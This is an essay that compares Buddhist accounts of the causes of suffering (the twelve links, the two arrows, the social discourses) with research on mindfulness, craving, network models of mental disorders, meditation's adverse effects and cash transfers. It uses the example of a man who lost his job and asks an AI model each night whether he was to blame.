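
The usual place to intervene is between feeling and craving, where some Western Buddhists teach that mindfulness can break the chain. The man would notice that the memory is unpleasant without trying to get rid of it. Brahm rejects this account. He argues that the forward sequence describes how the process continues, and that the cessation sequence, which begins with the end of ignorance, describes how it stops. As long as ignorance remains, feeling will sooner or later produce craving again, and ending ignorance takes much more than mindfulness.

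Brahm is probably right about what the texts require for a permanent end to craving. But he also grants that ordinary people do not crave after every feeling, so craving might not arise on a given evening even if ignorance remains. The man needs sleep more urgently than full awakening. Experiments are needed to find out whether mindfulness weakens the step from feeling to craving.

The graph also shows how different kinds of help would work. Paying the rent removes some of the contacts, such as letters from the landlord. Reassurance changes the feeling for an hour but doesn't change the step from feeling to craving. Questioning his belief that he must have an answer acts on clinging. An assistant that treats all of these as "support" cannot work out which to try when one fails.

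### Three lives, one evening, or no causal powers

Buddhaghosa, the fifth-century monk whose commentaries shaped the Theravāda school, spread the twelve links over three lives. He placed ignorance and formations in the previous life, the links from consciousness to becoming in the present one, and birth, ageing and death in the next.

Brahm defends this reading by citing the Buddha's definitions, which describe bodily birth and death. He writes that the word for death means "the death that you call an undertaker to settle". Some modern writers object that the Buddha called his teaching visible here and now, which they take to mean that each effect must follow its cause at once. Brahm replies that the Pāli term means "visible in this life", as opposed to after death. He adds that a cause may come long before its effect, as when someone dies eighty or a hundred years after being born.

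Someone who does not accept rebirth cannot use the beginning and end of this account, but can still use the part from the senses to clinging, which falls within the present life. In Brahm's view, past lives explain why a person can feel anything at all, but they do not always explain whether a feeling is pleasant or painful. He compares this to owning a television because of an earlier purchase, which need not determine which channel is on tonight. A helper who does not believe in rebirth can leave the capacity to feel to biology and attend to what makes a particular feeling pleasant or painful.

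The Thai monk Buddhadāsa (1906–1993) read all twelve links as a process within present experience, so they can be used without assuming rebirth. He took "birth" to mean the arising of the sense of "I", and held that the whole series can occur many times a day. On this reading, the man is "born" as a culprit when he starts to think of himself as the one to blame, and that culprit "dies" when a film distracts him.

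Buddhadāsa's reading is harder to defend as an account of what the early texts mean, because the aging they describe includes grey hair, which a sense of "I" does not get. It does resemble some older readings, though. Anālayo points to early scholastic works that apply all twelve links to a single moment, and to others that spread them over three lives. He considers the two compatible because both apply the same principle. He also cautions that the links are "not a cognitive model as such", which is a reason not to treat them as twelve stages that a psychologist should expect to find. Buddhadāsa's reading is still a reasonable hypothesis about the man's evening, and a helper can test it without deciding what the Buddha meant.

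Nāgārjuna, a Buddhist philosopher of about the second century, asked what it means for one thing to condition another. The philosopher Jay Garfield interprets him as denying that causes have a power of their own to produce their effects, while accepting that there are conditions, the things people cite when they explain or predict an event. For example, a light is on because someone flicked the switch, the wiring is sound and the bulb works. These conditions explain why the light is on, and supposing that the switch also has a hidden power to produce light would add nothing to the explanation.

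Of the three accounts, this one depends least on rebirth. It also helps us avoid the common mistake of treating the man's anxiety as a thing inside him that produces his questions. The anxiety consists partly of the questions, and it depends on the hour, the rent and the reply he expects. This account doesn't require hidden powers, and neither do Pearl's graphs, which represent what would happen if someone intervened.

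However, a helper needs to know more than which things regularly occur together, as the invented record of reassurance and bad sleep showed. Someone who rejects the idea of causal powers must still distinguish observing that two things occur together from changing one to see whether the other changes. Nāgārjuna's view is compatible with that distinction, but it does not identify which of the man's conditions would affect his suffering if changed.

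### Dharmakīrti: craving begins with "I" and "mine"

Dharmakīrti, an Indian Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, was more specific about where craving comes from. Eltschinger explains that he identified the ignorance at the root of suffering with the false belief in a self. People take a changing body and mind to be a lasting "I", and they take parts of the world to be "mine". The rest of the sequence follows from this belief:

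1. Whoever believes in a self loves it.
2. Out of that love, he craves whatever seems likely to please the self, and the craving hides its drawbacks from him.
3. He tries to get hold of the means to those pleasures.
4. His actions lead to a new birth, and so to more suffering.

Eltschinger thinks Dharmakīrti here divides the traditional eighth link in two, first love of the self and then craving for particular things. Hatred has the same origin, because people hate only what hinders or harms the self or the things they regard as belonging to it. Some of Dharmakīrti's commentators associated attachment with the self and hatred with everything other than the self. Eltschinger disagrees, because other people and things also arouse craving when they promise pleasure.

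On this account, the man both resents his manager and wishes for comfort because the job was *his* and the dismissal seems to be a verdict on *him*. The same memory would hardly trouble him if it concerned a stranger, just as the headman grieved only over people to whom he was attached. An assistant could apply this idea without telling the man that he has no self. It might ask whether losing one job is enough to make him "a failure".

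The claim that all craving depends on a belief in self is more doubtful. A hungry baby wants milk but presumably has no concept of a self. Dharmakīrti also speaks of an inborn belief in self, which the baby might have. But if someone with no concept of a self can have this belief, it is hard to say what evidence would show that someone lacked it.

Rebirth is the last step in Dharmakīrti's sequence, but the earlier steps do not depend on it. Eltschinger notes that some of the traditional links also operate within a few quick mental events. He cites the earlier philosopher Vasubandhu for three factors behind an episode of desire: a latent tendency that the person has not eliminated, an object that can arouse it, and "improper reflection", a mistaken way of attending to the object. According to Kamalaśīla, a later philosopher, the object first gives rise to a pleasant feeling, and in someone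 who sees it in terms of "I" and "mine", the feeling then activates a tendency left by earlier desires. He concludes that objects do not directly cause desire.

Buddhist scholars disagreed about how improper reflection and ignorance are related. Some held that improper reflection causes ignorance, some that ignorance causes improper reflection, and some that each conditions the other. Eltschinger declines to put all these mental events in a single order because he thinks any attempt would currently be speculation. A causal graph of them would have to leave the direction of some arrows undecided.

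### Is the chain too general to predict anything about one person?

Everyone has senses, contacts and feelings, and according to Buddhist teaching nearly everyone has ignorance and craving. So the chain alone cannot explain why the man asks about blame every night while a colleague who lost her job the same day sleeps well. Birth is a weak explanation of one villager's malaria for the same reason. Anālayo still considers birth a more thorough explanation of a death than cancer, because without the cancer the person would have died eventually anyway. That makes sense for a teacher seeking a way out of death altogether, but an oncologist has to know about the cancer to treat the patient.

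The objection is right about the chain alone. A general causal graph can't predict an individual case without details, and Vasubandhu's three factors indicate which details to look for. The man and his colleague may have received the same letter, so the object is the same. He may habitually take responsibility for other people's mistakes, which would be a tendency. He may read "we are reducing the team" as a judgement on his work, while she reads it as news about the budget. If these differences matter, changing how he reads the letter should reduce his distress even though the letter stays the same.

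A more serious worry is that the chain can explain anything after the fact. If the man is miserable, a defender of the chain can always find some craving in him, or call the craving subtle if none is visible. To guard against this, a helper has to assess craving separately from distress and say in advance what it expects.

There are two rival explanations for his nightly question. He may be asking out of an urge to be rid of the feeling, which each reassuring answer strengthens, or out of fear about the rent. If the first is correct, the urge should weaken if he spends some weeks noticing it without asking, even if he still owes the money. If the second is correct, he should gradually stop asking once the rent is paid, whether or not the assistant keeps reassuring him.

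## Does the evidence support the Buddhist account of mental causes?

Experimenters have tested parts of the Buddhist account, mostly on pain, which is easy to produce and measure. The claim they test comes from a discourse about two arrows. In Nyanaponika's translation, *Sallatha Sutta*, an untaught person who is hurt grieves, laments and beats his breast. He has a bodily feeling and a mental one, as if a second arrow had followed the first. In the Chinese version, translated in Dharma Pearls' *The Related Discourses*, a trained disciple may be in pain severe enough to kill him and still feel only one arrow, because he doesn't lament the injustice of it.

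According to the discourse, the second arrow comes from resisting the pain. Resistance is an urge to be rid of an experience, so it counts as craving. This account makes three claims that need different evidence: pain and the reaction to it can each change without the other, training can change the reaction, and the reaction depends on craving rather than on something else, such as expectation or breathing rate.

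### Can pain hurt as much and bother us less?

Pain researchers ask volunteers to rate both the intensity of their pain and its unpleasantness. They explain the difference by comparing pain to the sound of a radio. Intensity is like the volume, while unpleasantness depends on the volume and on other things too. For example, a neighbour's music can be much harder to bear than one's own even when it is no louder.

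Zeidan, Emerson and colleagues randomly assigned 75 healthy people with no meditation experience to four groups, each of which had four sessions (*Mindfulness Meditation-Based Pain Relief Employs Different Neural Mechanisms Than Placebo*, 2015).

- **Mindfulness.** Volunteers learned to follow the breath, notice thoughts and feelings without judging them, and treat sensations as fleeting.
- **Sham meditation.** Volunteers believed they were learning mindfulness, but the instructor only told them every few minutes to take a deep breath "as we sit here in meditation".
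- **Placebo cream.** Volunteers received petroleum jelly and heard that it was an anaesthetic. The researchers secretly turned down the heat after applying it, so that it seemed to work.
- **Audiobook.** Volunteers listened to a natural history of an English village.

The researchers then put everyone in a brain scanner and applied two rounds of 49°C heat to the calf, the first while they rested. Before the second round, the two meditation groups began meditating, the placebo group received the cream again, and the audiobook group lay still with their eyes closed. The ratings changed from the first round to the second as follows.

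| Group | People | Intensity | Unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | 17 | −27% | −44% |
| Sham meditation | 20 | −8% | −27% |
| Placebo cream | 19 | −11% | −13% |
| Audiobook | 19 | +14% | +18% |

Mindfulness did better than every alternative on both ratings. The comparison with the sham is the most useful, because the sham group had the same teacher, room and posture as the mindfulness group and also believed they were meditating. Mindfulness reduced unpleasantness more than the sham did, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

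The result also fits the two arrows less neatly than it first appears to. Mindfulness reduced the intensity of the pain, so it weakened the first arrow too. And unpleasantness fell by 19 percentage points more than intensity in the sham group, compared with 17 points more in the mindfulness group, though nobody had taught the sham group to watch sensations without judging them. They had slowed their breathing from about 17 breaths a minute to 11, and they thought they were meditating, which may have been enough to make the heat less bothersome.

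Brain scans complicate the simile further. NCCIH's *Mindfulness Meditation and Placebo Modulate Different Brain Patterns To Reduce Pain* (2024) describes an analysis of pooled data from 115 people in two earlier trials. Its sham and placebo groups are the same size as those of 2015, so it probably reuses many of the same volunteers and isn't an independent replication. Mindfulness weakened two patterns of brain activity, one that tracks the painful stimulus itself and one linked to negative emotion. The placebo cream weakened a different pattern involving expectation and a sense of control. In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, a study of 392 people, a placebo likewise relieved pain without weakening the stimulus-tracking pattern.

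These scans are good evidence that mindfulness is more than a placebo. But if the researchers have interpreted the patterns correctly, mindfulness also dulls the first arrow, the physical pain, while the placebo, petroleum jelly, acts mainly on the second, the mental reaction to that pain. A reader of the discourse probably wouldn't expect either result.

Longer courses have given weaker results. *Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training* randomly assigned people to an eight-week mindfulness course, a health course of the same length with an equally supportive group, or a waiting list. Ninety-one people gave usable data both before and after. On a scale from 0 to 20, unpleasantness fell by about 1.0 point after the mindfulness course and 1.2 points after the health course, and hardly changed on the waiting list. The stimulus-tracking brain pattern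 fell more after mindfulness, but the participants reported no extra relief. In another randomised trial, *Neurobiological Aspects of Mindfulness in Pain Autoregulation*, the trainers avoided the word "pain" to avoid raising expectations, and the training neither reduced pain nor raised tolerance of it.

The two ratings separate most clearly in people who have meditated for years. *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief* summarises a 2013 experiment by Lutz and colleagues in which 14 expert meditators and 14 novices rated hot stimuli as equally intense, but the experts found them less unpleasant. The researchers who ran the eight-week trial also compared 30 long-term meditators with 115 people who had never meditated. The meditators' ratings were 1.6 points lower for intensity and 3.6 points lower for unpleasantness, a difference of about one standard deviation.

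*Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, a 2025 review, describes a similar pattern in 27 Tibetan Buddhist practitioners who averaged 41,357 hours of experience, equivalent to eight hours a day for about fourteen years. The researchers who studied them traced the relief to "cognitive defusion", a habit of experiencing thoughts and emotions from a distance, which is close to what the discourse describes. But nobody assigned these people to meditate, and people who mind discomfort less to begin with are more likely to keep meditating for that long.

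Together, the pain studies provide strong evidence that people can find the same pain more or less bearable, and that a few days of training can make a difference. They provide much less evidence about craving, because participants reported how unpleasant the heat was, not how badly they wanted it to stop.

### Does weaker craving mean fewer cigarettes?

Craving is easier to measure in smokers, who can rate their urges and count their cigarettes. A 2011 randomised trial by the psychiatrist Judson Brewer and his colleagues compared mindfulness training with a standard stop-smoking course. The mindfulness group did better, and more of them were still abstinent some months later.

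Hani Elwafi, Brewer and others then studied the link between craving and smoking among the people who had received the mindfulness training. At the start, those who craved more also smoked more, but by the end of the course this relationship was much weaker. This suggests that training might help people avoid acting on an urge they still have. In terms of the twelve links, the break would come after craving, rather than between feeling and craving, where some Western teachers look for it.

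But a correlation can shrink simply because many people in the group have cut down or quit, which makes their cigarette counts more alike and leaves less variation to explain. An analysis of the trained group alone also can't show whether the ordinary course would have weakened the link just as much.

In 2013 Brewer, Elwafi and Jake Davis compared dependent origination with reward learning, through which people and animals learn to repeat whatever brought them pleasure or relief. A cue such as stress produces an unpleasant feeling, which produces a craving for a cigarette. Smoking takes the feeling away for a while, and the memory of that relief makes the next cue more powerful. The man's nightly question could work in the same way, with the assistant's reassurance in place of the cigarette.

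The comparison makes the Buddhist sequence easier to test, because psychologists know how to study reward learning, but it doesn't itself test the sequence. Reward learning also explains the habit without appealing to ignorance or a belief in self, so evidence for the loop doesn't particularly support the Buddhist claim that these lie behind it.

Later trials have not confirmed early signs that mindfulness is a better way to quit smoking. *Mindfulness for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, pooled three trials with 542 participants that compared mindfulness with another treatment of equal intensity. The risk ratio was 0.99, where 1 means that both groups were equally likely to quit. The uncertainty was wide, ranging from about a third fewer people quitting with mindfulness to nearly half more.

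A 2023 trial, *Effect of a mindfulness training app on a cigarette quit attempt*, was a little more encouraging. Among all 213 people randomised, the odds of being abstinent on a given day were 1.9 times as high with the mindfulness app, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.99 to 3.63, just included no effect. In an analysis of 174 of them, an estimated 36 per cent of the mindfulness group stayed abstinent throughout the final week, against 26 per cent of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mindfulness is reasonable to offer smokers, but there is little evidence that targeting craving this way works better than the usual advice and support.

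### What if symptoms cause one another?

The craving loop has no single cause, since the cue, the urge and the relief each keep the others going. The psychologist Denny Borsboom proposed in 2017 that mental disorders in general work like this. Jones, Heeren and McNally contrast his theory with the usual view in *A network theory of mental disorders* (2017), a commentary with the same title as Borsboom's paper. On the usual view, a hidden condition such as "major depression" causes all of a patient's symptoms. In Borsboom's theory, the symptoms cause one another, and the disorder is the network they form.

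*Perceived Causal Networks* gives the example of someone whose poor sleep takes away her pleasure in things. This makes her feel worthless, and feeling worthless keeps her awake. Such a loop could keep a depression going long after the event that triggered it. For the man who lost his job, the assistant might become part of the loop. He stays up asking it whether he was to blame, writes a poor application the next day because he is tired, and gets another rejection to ask about.

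The network theory resembles dependent origination, as Garfield reads it in Nāgārjuna, because both explain things by their conditions instead of a hidden essence. But the theory is harder to reconcile with the second noble truth, which identifies craving as the origin of suffering. A network need not have a root cause. Craving could be one symptom among several, neither the first cause nor the easiest to change, and it might be easier to improve a person's sleep.

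The theory's weak point is its evidence that the arrows between symptoms are causal. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* notes that Borsboom and his colleagues defend the arrows by appealing to common sense, such as the obvious fact that insomnia can lead to fatigue. Critics can reply that a causal link may seem sensible and still be false.

Researchers and therapists have two main ways of drawing such a network for a single patient. One is to ask her which of her problems cause which, as in the perceived networks above. This is quick, and she may know things that no questionnaire would pick up. But the resulting network shows her beliefs, and people can be wrong about the causes of their own distress. The man, for example, doesn't know whether he caused his dismissal, so a network based on his answers could get that link wrong.

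The other way is to have the patient rate each symptom on a phone several times a day for some weeks. A common statistical model then predicts each rating from all the ratings at the previous prompt:

$$x_{i,t+1} = c_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_{j,t} + e_{i,t+1}$$

Here $x_{j,t}$ is the strength of symptom $j$ at prompt $t$, $c_i$ is a constant and $e$ is the prediction error. If $a_{ij}$ is clearly above zero, high ratings for symptom $j$ tend to come before high ratings for symptom $i$, and the researcher draws an arrow from $j$ to $i$.

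The arrow shows which variable predicts the other. A confounder outside the model, such as a rejection letter that both worries the man and disrupts his sleep, could produce the same arrow. The coefficients come from observational data, but a therapist deciding where to intervene needs to know the effects of intervening, which Pearl writes with the $do$ operator.

These maps are also likely to be unstable. A map of ten symptoms has a hundred coefficients to estimate, but five prompts a day for four weeks give at most 140 sets of answers, and most people skip some. Many of the arrows will be noise, and leaving out one symptom can change the arrows between the others. The patient's life also changes, so a map of the month after the dismissal may be no use once the man has a new job.

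A therapist can check a single-patient map by fitting the model to the first two weeks of data and seeing how well it predicts the next two. A better test is to change one thing and watch what follows. Used this way, the map is a list of guesses to try out, which is still more than she could learn about one patient from the general chain.

### Mindfulness lessons in British schools

If people suffer partly from how they react to distress, and training can change those reactions, it seems sensible to teach the skill early. The MYRIAD trial (My Resilience in Adolescence) tested this in 84 British secondary schools. In *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*, Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) followed 8,376 pupils, most of them aged 11 to 13. Teachers in 43 schools gave ten mindfulness lessons, while the other 41 schools served as the comparison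 group and continued their usual social and emotional teaching.

A year later the lessons had made no difference to the risk of depression, to social and behavioural difficulties or to well-being. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They found differences of 0.02 or less, with confidence intervals that extended no further than 0.07 in either direction. On five of 28 secondary measures, including hyperactivity and panic symptoms, the mindfulness group did slightly worse at some point.

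This is about as good as evidence gets on whether to put these lessons in every school, but it is a much weaker test of the two arrows because the lessons hardly taught mindfulness. Pupils attended nine of the ten sessions on average, but they seldom practised at home, scoring 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 5. At the end of the course, their mindfulness skills were, if anything, slightly lower than the other pupils'.

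*School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues, 2022) looked for groups of pupils who had done better or worse. It found that children whose mindfulness skills had improved during the term tended to have better mental health a year later. That fits the Buddhist account, but the lessons hadn't caused the improvement in skills. Something else, such as parents who stopped fighting that term, might well have made a child both calmer and happier.

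The researchers also grouped pupils by their risk of mental health problems at the start. Among those at high risk, pupils who had the mindfulness lessons scored 1.5 points worse on the depression questionnaire a year later than similar pupils in the other schools (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 2.6). Their well-being scores were 0.9 points lower. The depression difference is roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, and the researchers considered neither difference clinically relevant. They also ran a great many tests and report no more significant results overall than would be expected by chance.

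So the possible harm to at-risk pupils is a reason for caution, not an established fact. Montero-Marin and colleagues plausibly suggest that short lessons can make children more aware of upsetting thoughts without giving them enough help to cope, especially if the trouble lies in their circumstances. For example, a child who worries because there isn't enough money at home gains little from noticing the worry more clearly.

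### How often does meditation cause distress?

Adults report bad experiences with meditation too. In an international survey, *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation*, 22 per cent of regular meditators recalled unpleasant experiences. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation* (2026) reports that earlier studies found rates of 31 to 58 per cent, depending on how researchers asked, and that about 9 per cent of practitioners found it harder to function.

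The most alarming figures come from *The varieties of contemplative experience*, a study of Western Buddhists who had had difficulties. Their symptoms typically lasted one to three years, 17 per cent reported suicidality, and 17 per cent needed a hospital stay. For 72 per cent, the trouble began during or soon after a retreat. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* points out that the researchers accepted only people who had already had trouble, 60 in all, so these percentages don't show how common such trouble is.

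People may also blame meditation for distress they would have had anyway. In *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied distressed adults who were using a meditation app for four weeks. Of the 396 who answered the questions about bad experiences, 40 reported distress that seemed to be caused by the app, and about 3 per cent said it had impaired their functioning. But the 47 who had done no guided meditation, or only a five-minute introduction, reported such experiences at a similar rate.

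The evidence is somewhat too weak to support Beloborodova and colleagues' conclusion that meditation did not cause these experiences. At a rate of one in ten, only about five of the 47 would report distress, so the comparison could miss even a fairly large difference. People were also not randomly assigned to skip the meditations, and some may have skipped them because they already felt bad. A quarter of the people who began the study never answered these questions.

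The same paper reviews three earlier randomised trials of digital programmes, which provide better support. In each, people assigned to meditate were less likely to get worse than people on a waiting list. An app that someone uses for an hour or so a month is therefore probably safe for most users, though long retreats may still seriously harm a few people. In both of Beloborodova and colleagues' samples, lonelier people reported more distress. This matters for an AI whose users often write to it late at night because nobody else is awake.

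### Is craving behind all of it?

None of this research shows that craving is the root of all distress, and it is hard to see how it could. The third noble truth concerns people in whom craving has ceased completely, and no laboratory has a group of such people to study. If an expert meditator still finds the heat unpleasant, a defender of this view can say that some craving remains. If a health course makes pain as bearable as a mindfulness course does, the defender can say that the health course must also have weakened craving, even though it never mentioned craving. The pain studies did not measure craving separately, so they can't rule out these replies.

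The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people's reactions to pain affect how much they suffer from it. Some of those reactions can change within days. The resulting relief may come from resisting the pain less, breathing more slowly or expecting to feel better, and probably from a mixture that differs between people. Distress also has causes, such as poverty, that a change of attitude doesn't remove.

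Given this evidence, an assistant could tell the man that some people find an urge easier to bear when they watch it for a few minutes without acting on it, and ask whether he would like to try that before asking his question again. The evidence does not justify telling him that he suffers because he craves an answer. If he tries watching the urge and feels worse after a week, the assistant should take that seriously and help him stop, especially if he was already depressed when he began.

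## Which causes of suffering lie in society?

Watching an urge does not remove material causes of suffering, such as being unable to pay rent. Early Buddhist texts recognise social causes too. Three discourses in the Pāli Canon trace suffering through royal policy, poverty and the guarding of property.

### The king who gave nothing to the poor

In *The Wheel-Turning Monarch*, a translation of the *Cakkavatti-Sīhanāda Sutta*, the Buddha describes a line of just kings whose duties included giving money to the penniless. Then a new king ruled by his own ideas, and the country stopped prospering. He asked his ministers about the old duties and began to protect his subjects properly, but he still gave the poor nothing. The story continues as follows.

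1. Poverty spreads.
2. A man steals and tells the king that he cannot survive otherwise. The king gives him money to support his family and start working.
3. The king does the same for another thief. People hear that he pays thieves, so more of them steal.
4. The king realises that the payments encourage theft and has the next thief beheaded.
5. People hear about that as well. They have swords made, raid villages and behead the people they rob.
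6. Killing becomes common, and so does lying, which starts when an accused thief denies the theft to the king. Other vices follow, and over the generations human life shortens from 80,000 years to 100.

The lifespans are legendary, but the story's account of incentives is shrewd. The country prospered when earlier kings gave money to the poor, but theft increased under this king because he gave money only to poor men who had stolen. Someone who recorded only the payments and thefts during his reign might conclude that helping the poor causes crime. Tan suggests in *Cakkavatti Sihanada Sutta* that the king's reforms came too late or were incomplete.

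The Buddha then predicts that life will get worse until people live for only ten years and spend seven days slaughtering one another. The survivors, who have hidden in forests and mountains, agree to stop killing, and lifespans grow again. The recovery starts with people changing their behavior, even though a failure of policy started the decline, so the original cause of a problem may not be the best place to intervene later.

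### Seed, capital and wages

*With Kūṭadanta*, a translation of the *Kūṭadanta Sutta*, begins with a brahmin who has 3,500 animals ready for sacrifice and asks the Buddha how to perform the ritual. The Buddha tells him about a rich king who wanted to hold a great sacrifice while bandits were raiding his towns and roads. The king's priest advised him not to raise taxes for it. He also warned that executing, imprisoning or banishing the bandits would fail, because those who survived would come back. He proposed a different plan:

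1. The king gives seed and fodder to farmers and herders, funds to traders, and food and wages to people in government service.
2. They become busy with their own work and stop troubling the country.
3. The country becomes safe, and people can live as if their doors were open.
4. The king's revenues grow.

The king follows the advice and it works, but this is a story, and the Buddhist Publication Society's *The Kūṭadanta Sutta* suggests that even the brahmin is probably fictional. The plan depends on people raiding because they lack a livelihood, which would not be true of every bandit. It also offers nothing to people who cannot work, whom the kings in the other story would have helped.

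### From craving to the sword

The chain that runs from craving to violence comes from the *Mahānidāna Sutta*, the same discourse in which the Buddha asks Ānanda to imagine a world without birth. In Sujato's translation, *The Great Discourse on Causation*, the steps are:

1. Craving leads people to seek things.
2. Seeking leads to gaining possessions.
3. Gaining possessions leads to assessing them.
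4. Assessing leads to desire and lust.
5. Desire and lust lead to attachment.
6. Attachment leads to possessiveness.
7. Possessiveness leads to stinginess.
8. Stinginess leads to safeguarding.
9. Safeguarding leads people to take up weapons, quarrel and lie.

The Buddha tests these steps the same way he tests the link between birth and death. He asks whether there would still be weapons and quarrels if nobody anywhere guarded anything, and Ānanda says there would not. Ānanda agrees too readily, since the robbers in the story of the king make swords to take other people's property, and people also fight over insults. Guarding property is a plausible cause of violence, but some violence can happen without it.

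This chain may explain the king's behavior better than the thief's. The Buddha does not say why the king withheld the money, but possessiveness is one possible reason. If so, the king's craving left his subjects hungry. People can suffer because of someone else's craving as well as their own, although the second noble truth is easy to read as a claim only about their own. A helper who looks only at the thief to explain his distress could miss its cause.

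### Does poverty cause depression, or depression poverty?

The old stories show that Buddhists thought about social causes, but they aren't evidence that poverty causes distress. *Poverty, Depression, and Anxiety* (Ridley, Rao et al., 2020) reviews modern evidence and reports that, within a community, common mental illnesses such as depression and anxiety are 1.5 to 3 times as frequent among the poorest people as among the richest. Poverty could cause mental illness, known as "social causation", or mental illness could cause poverty, known as "social drift" (Romero et al., 2021). A third factor, such as poor physical health, could also cause both.

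People may lose their jobs because they are depressed. Factory closures help to show whether losing a job also harms mental health, because they put people out of work whether or not they were already depressed. In Austria, people who lost their jobs in plant closures were more likely afterwards to use antidepressants and to need hospital treatment for mental illness.

Randomised trials provide stronger evidence. If chance decides who receives money, the recipients should not differ systematically from the others in health, character or anything else, measured or not. In one Kenyan trial that Ridley and colleagues describe, poor households received cash worth about three to twelve months of income. Almost three years later, the recipients scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on a depression scale than people who had received nothing.

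Lotteries also hand out money by chance, but people who buy more tickets win more often. Studies that fully account for the number of tickets bought find that winning has little or no effect on mental health. Some of these studies come from Sweden, where generous social insurance makes losing a job or falling ill less of a financial threat. Ridley and colleagues suggest that money may help partly by reducing uncertainty. They also cite an experiment in Oregon in which largely free health insurance reduced depression among people on low incomes by about a quarter within months, apparently without any change in their physical health or mental health care.

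The same review also finds causation in the other direction. In Goa, India, researchers randomly assigned 495 depressed adults to enhanced usual care or a short course of behavioural activation, a therapy that helps people return to rewarding activities. Three months later, 64 per cent of the therapy group were in remission, compared with 39 per cent of the usual-care group, and the therapy group could work 2.3 more days a month than the other group. After a year, the therapy group's mood was still better, but the difference in days worked was no longer statistically significant.

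### Cash and suicide in Indonesia

*Income Shocks and Suicides* (Christian, Hensel and Roth, 2018) studies a government programme that gave very poor Indonesian families cash worth about a tenth of their yearly spending. The government chose which subdistricts received the programme first partly by how poor they were, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading.

The researchers instead compared changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suicides fell from 2.3 to 2.1 per 100,000 people where the money arrived, and rose from 1.9 to 2.1 elsewhere. The two rates are now equal, which might suggest that the programme did nothing. But suicides fell by 0.2 in one group and rose by 0.2 in the other, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 0.4. The full model is:

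$$y_{st} = \delta\,\text{Treat}_{st} + \alpha_s + \varphi_t + \varepsilon_{st}$$

Here $y_{st}$ is the suicide rate in subdistrict $s$ in year $t$, and $\text{Treat}_{st}$ is 1 once the programme has started there and 0 before. The term $\alpha_s$ accounts for fixed features of a subdistrict, such as its remoteness, and $\varphi_t$ accounts for anything that affects the whole country in a given year, such as a rise in fuel prices. The remaining error is $\varepsilon_{st}$. The effect of the programme is $\delta$, which Christian and colleagues estimated at 0.36 fewer suicides per 100,000 people a year, a fall of about 18 per cent.

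The method assumes that, without the programme, suicide rates in the chosen subdistricts and the others would have followed parallel paths. A confounder that changed in the chosen subdistricts just as the money arrived could violate that assumption. Nobody can test the assumption directly, but the researchers found that the paths had been similar before the programme began.

The researchers checked this result in two other ways. In some subdistricts, the programme was assigned at random. The estimated reduction there was similar, at 0.34, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. They also looked at rainfall, which raises farmers' incomes and which officials can't direct towards needy places. There were fewer suicides in wetter years. Rain might affect people's mood directly, but it was associated with less depression only among farmers, which suggests that it worked through their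 income.

Families had to use health and education services to receive the cash, so clinic visits, rather than the cash itself, might have prevented some of the suicides. The rainfall result also helps with this problem, because rain came with no such requirement.

The suicide figures are rough. Village heads reported them, and the census question changed from whether there had been any suicides to how many, and later included attempts. Even so, the different comparisons give consistent results, which are good evidence that extra income prevented some suicides. Cash reduced suicides most in areas suffering from drought.

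### How much does money help?

Cash transfers improve well-being slightly on average. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* pooled 45 studies with 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. After two years on average, recipients scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on happiness and life satisfaction and 0.07 higher on mental health. Orkin and Ridley calculate in *Psychology and Cash Transfers* that an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations moves about 3 to 5 people in every hundred below the usual cutoff for likely depression.

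Losing a job lowers mental health by about 0.38 standard deviations, according to an estimate Orkin and Ridley cite. That is larger than the benefit found in studies of modest payments, which suggests that such a payment would not undo the harm of unemployment, although the studies involve different populations. A job also provides more than money. In a trial Orkin and Ridley describe, among refugees in Bangladesh who had little chance of finding work, doing a paid job improved mental health four times as much as receiving the same payment without working.

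Ideas for India's *What broad lessons have we learned from 115 studies* describes randomised research on 72 programmes in 34 countries that gave cash without conditions. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2026) finds that such programmes increase work and income on average, contrary to the common worry that cash discourages people from working. The rules about who receives cash still matter, as the king found when he paid thieves.

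Few studies have compared cash with therapy in the same population. In a Kenyan trial that Orkin and Ridley describe, cash reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety among people on low incomes, while a more expensive course of cognitive behavioural therapy did not, even for those who were depressed. Therapy usually works better for depression than it did in this trial, so the result is a weak reason to prefer cash. In another trial, people with depression improved when they received both treatment and help with earning a living, but neither worked on its own.

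### Is mindfulness treating the wrong patient?

In *McMindfulness* (2019), the management scholar Ronald Purser argues that the mindfulness industry shifts responsibility for social problems from society to the individual when it offers training without social change. In *McMindfulness and The Mantra of Stress*, he grants that mindfulness helps people face pain, but complains that its teachers treat stress as an inevitable part of modern life and ignore external causes such as capitalism.

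Therapy is open to the same complaint. The New Statesman reports that George Osborne, as Britain's chancellor, introduced therapy for 40,000 people on Jobseeker's Allowance, an unemployment benefit, as part of a plan to get them back to work. Some of them were no doubt depressed, and the Goa trial suggests that treatment could have helped them work, but therapy doesn't create jobs in a town that has lost its main employer.

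Purser is right that a successful treatment doesn't show what caused the problem. If therapy lifts the mood of someone who has lost his job, the job loss may still have caused his depression. And if three hundred people from the same closed factory each ask an AI whether they were to blame, and it discusses only self-blame with each of them, it will overlook the closure they have in common.

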